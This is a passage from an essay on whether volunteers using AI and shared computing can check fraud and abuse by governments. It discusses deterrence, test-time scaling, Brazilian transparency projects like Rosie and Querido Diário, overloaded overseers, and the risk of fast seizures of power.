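For many checks, though, the weaker side needs enough coverage, not superiority. With a thousand times as many machines as the volunteers, a ministry could read ten million pages in three seconds instead of 50 minutes, but it would find roughly the same suspicious payments. What deters an official is the chance of punishment. If fraud brings a gain g when it succeeds and a loss f when it is punished, and the chance of punishment is c, it doesn't pay when

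c > g / (g + f).

The ministry's computing power doesn't appear in this formula. If volunteers find 90% of frauds and punishment always follows, even a penalty of an eighth of the gain is enough to deter fraud. The argument assumes that officials weigh risks in this way, and no experiment has tested it for a pool of this kind.

It is also weaker when the stronger side changes its behaviour in response. Officials who expect a model to read their tenders could have another model write convincing bids from companies that don't exist. Forethought says checking an institution's claims becomes substantially harder when the institution manipulates the data it hands over. Citizens also can only read what they can get. More computing power doesn't give them access to a ministry's messages, though the state may be able to read theirs.

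In a direct contest, relative strength matters more. Brazil's courts have used AI since at least 2019 to sort cases and draft routine orders, and in 2025 the supreme court's backlog fell to its lowest level in 33 years. Lawyers adopted AI too, and Schneier and Sanders report that new cases have increased by nearly 40% in five years. They call this an arms race but don't think it is necessarily bad for litigants to regain the upper hand.

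How much a richer opponent gains from extra computing on a single hard task may be changing. James Tillman, writing for Forethought (2026) in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that stop improving once they use more computing per task than they did in training from models that continue to improve. If f(C) is the performance that the earlier trend predicts for an amount of computing C, and N is roughly the most the model used per task in training, performance beyond N is

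f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N)).

Spending more than N on a task is a waste when p is 0, while the earlier trend continues when p is 1. Tillman believes developers only began to achieve a p well above zero in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects this to be easier where a model can detect small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking.

Tillman writes about AI developers and says little about oversight, but his reasoning also applies to a ministry with a large data centre. If p is high for hacking, the ministry's advantage in attacking a network grows with its budget. A volunteer with a single graphics card can judge whether a contract is suspicious almost as well as the ministry can if p is near zero for that task. Tillman counts adding agents as a way to use more computing, so a pool of computers could also benefit. However, in Kim and colleagues' tests with 2025 models,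 larger teams of agents soon stopped helping.

### More findings than people can handle

Finding fraud doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. The volunteers behind Rosie were disappointed that the federal authorities didn't prosecute the politicians they had reported. Sanders and Schneier write that the authorities didn't reply in 80% of cases. Even if they had punished someone in the other 20%, finding 90% of frauds would have given a c of only 18%, and the penalty would have had to be more than four and a half times the gain. Publicity worked better, as some politicians returned the money when the volunteers named them on social media.

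Groups that check power are also short of people. Ryan Sabalow, a reporter at CalMatters, told the National Press Foundation that the AI tips still need journalists who have sources and understand how politics works behind the scenes. Open Knowledge Brasil has shrunk from 15 staff to eight, all part-time. Rosie's code has had no substantial update for about six years, and many similar projects around the world have closed, most often because they ran out of money or the organisation broke down. A pool saves such groups the cost of computing, but that cost rarely stopped them. AI coding tools might help more, since they let fewer and less specialised people maintain the software.

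The stronger side can deliberately give overseers more material to review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns that outside groups could use AI to influence agencies, building on existing campaigns that present organised comments as the views of ordinary citizens. An overseer then has to work out which comments are genuine before answering any of them. An organiser of volunteers can at least avoid adding to the workload by ranking findings and sending prosecutors ten well-documented cases instead of a thousand suspicions.

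Overseers also have to want to use what they receive. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes this point about legislators' offices, which give power away if they use AI mainly to turn party leaders' wishes into bills. They could instead use it to listen to more constituents and argue for their own positions.

### Slow checks and fast seizures of power

A more serious worry is that oversight comes too late. One danger Forethought describes is a commander using military AI to seize a capital overnight, which an investigation that takes weeks can't stop. OpenAI makes the milder argument that small teams with paper-era methods can hardly review systems that operate at machine speed. OpenAI is promoting its own tools here, but the difference in speed is real.

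Evidence gathered beforehand can still matter in a crisis. Querido Diário had been collecting gazettes for about three years when floods in the state of Rio Grande do Sul killed at least 160 people in 2024. Because the collection already existed, journalists at The Intercept could search it while the disaster was still news. They used it to show that the chief inspector responsible for assessing a flood-protection contractor had later joined that contractor's leadership. An official investigation later called the flooding an act of nature, though it noted failures in the floodgates, pumps and dikes.

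The flood was a much easier case than a coup would be, because nobody was arresting journalists or shutting down the internet. During a coup, a file on a general's secret payments might persuade some officers or judges to refuse his orders, but there is no example of this from the AI era. Many people would also need to have copies of the file already. Dispersed computers are better than a data centre here, because soldiers can occupy a data centre in a morning but can't easily collect copies from a thousand homes.

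For urgent work whose steps have to run in order, a group can turn to one well-equipped ally. Hugging Face's defence is the best evidence that this can work, though the company owned its servers and didn't need to ask for help. A campaign group would need a university, a friendly company or another country to lend it a machine and keep its secrets.

Switzerland has gone some way towards creating such an ally. Two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a model with open weights, code and training data. Schneier and Sanders judged in late 2025 that it was about a year behind the leading companies' models. OpenAI's programme is narrower because its tools are for authorised government overseers, and only authorised officials will see the findings. Journalists and opposition parties would need another provider, and they would be wise to reach an agreement before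 a crisis, because during one the government could order the ally to switch the machine off.
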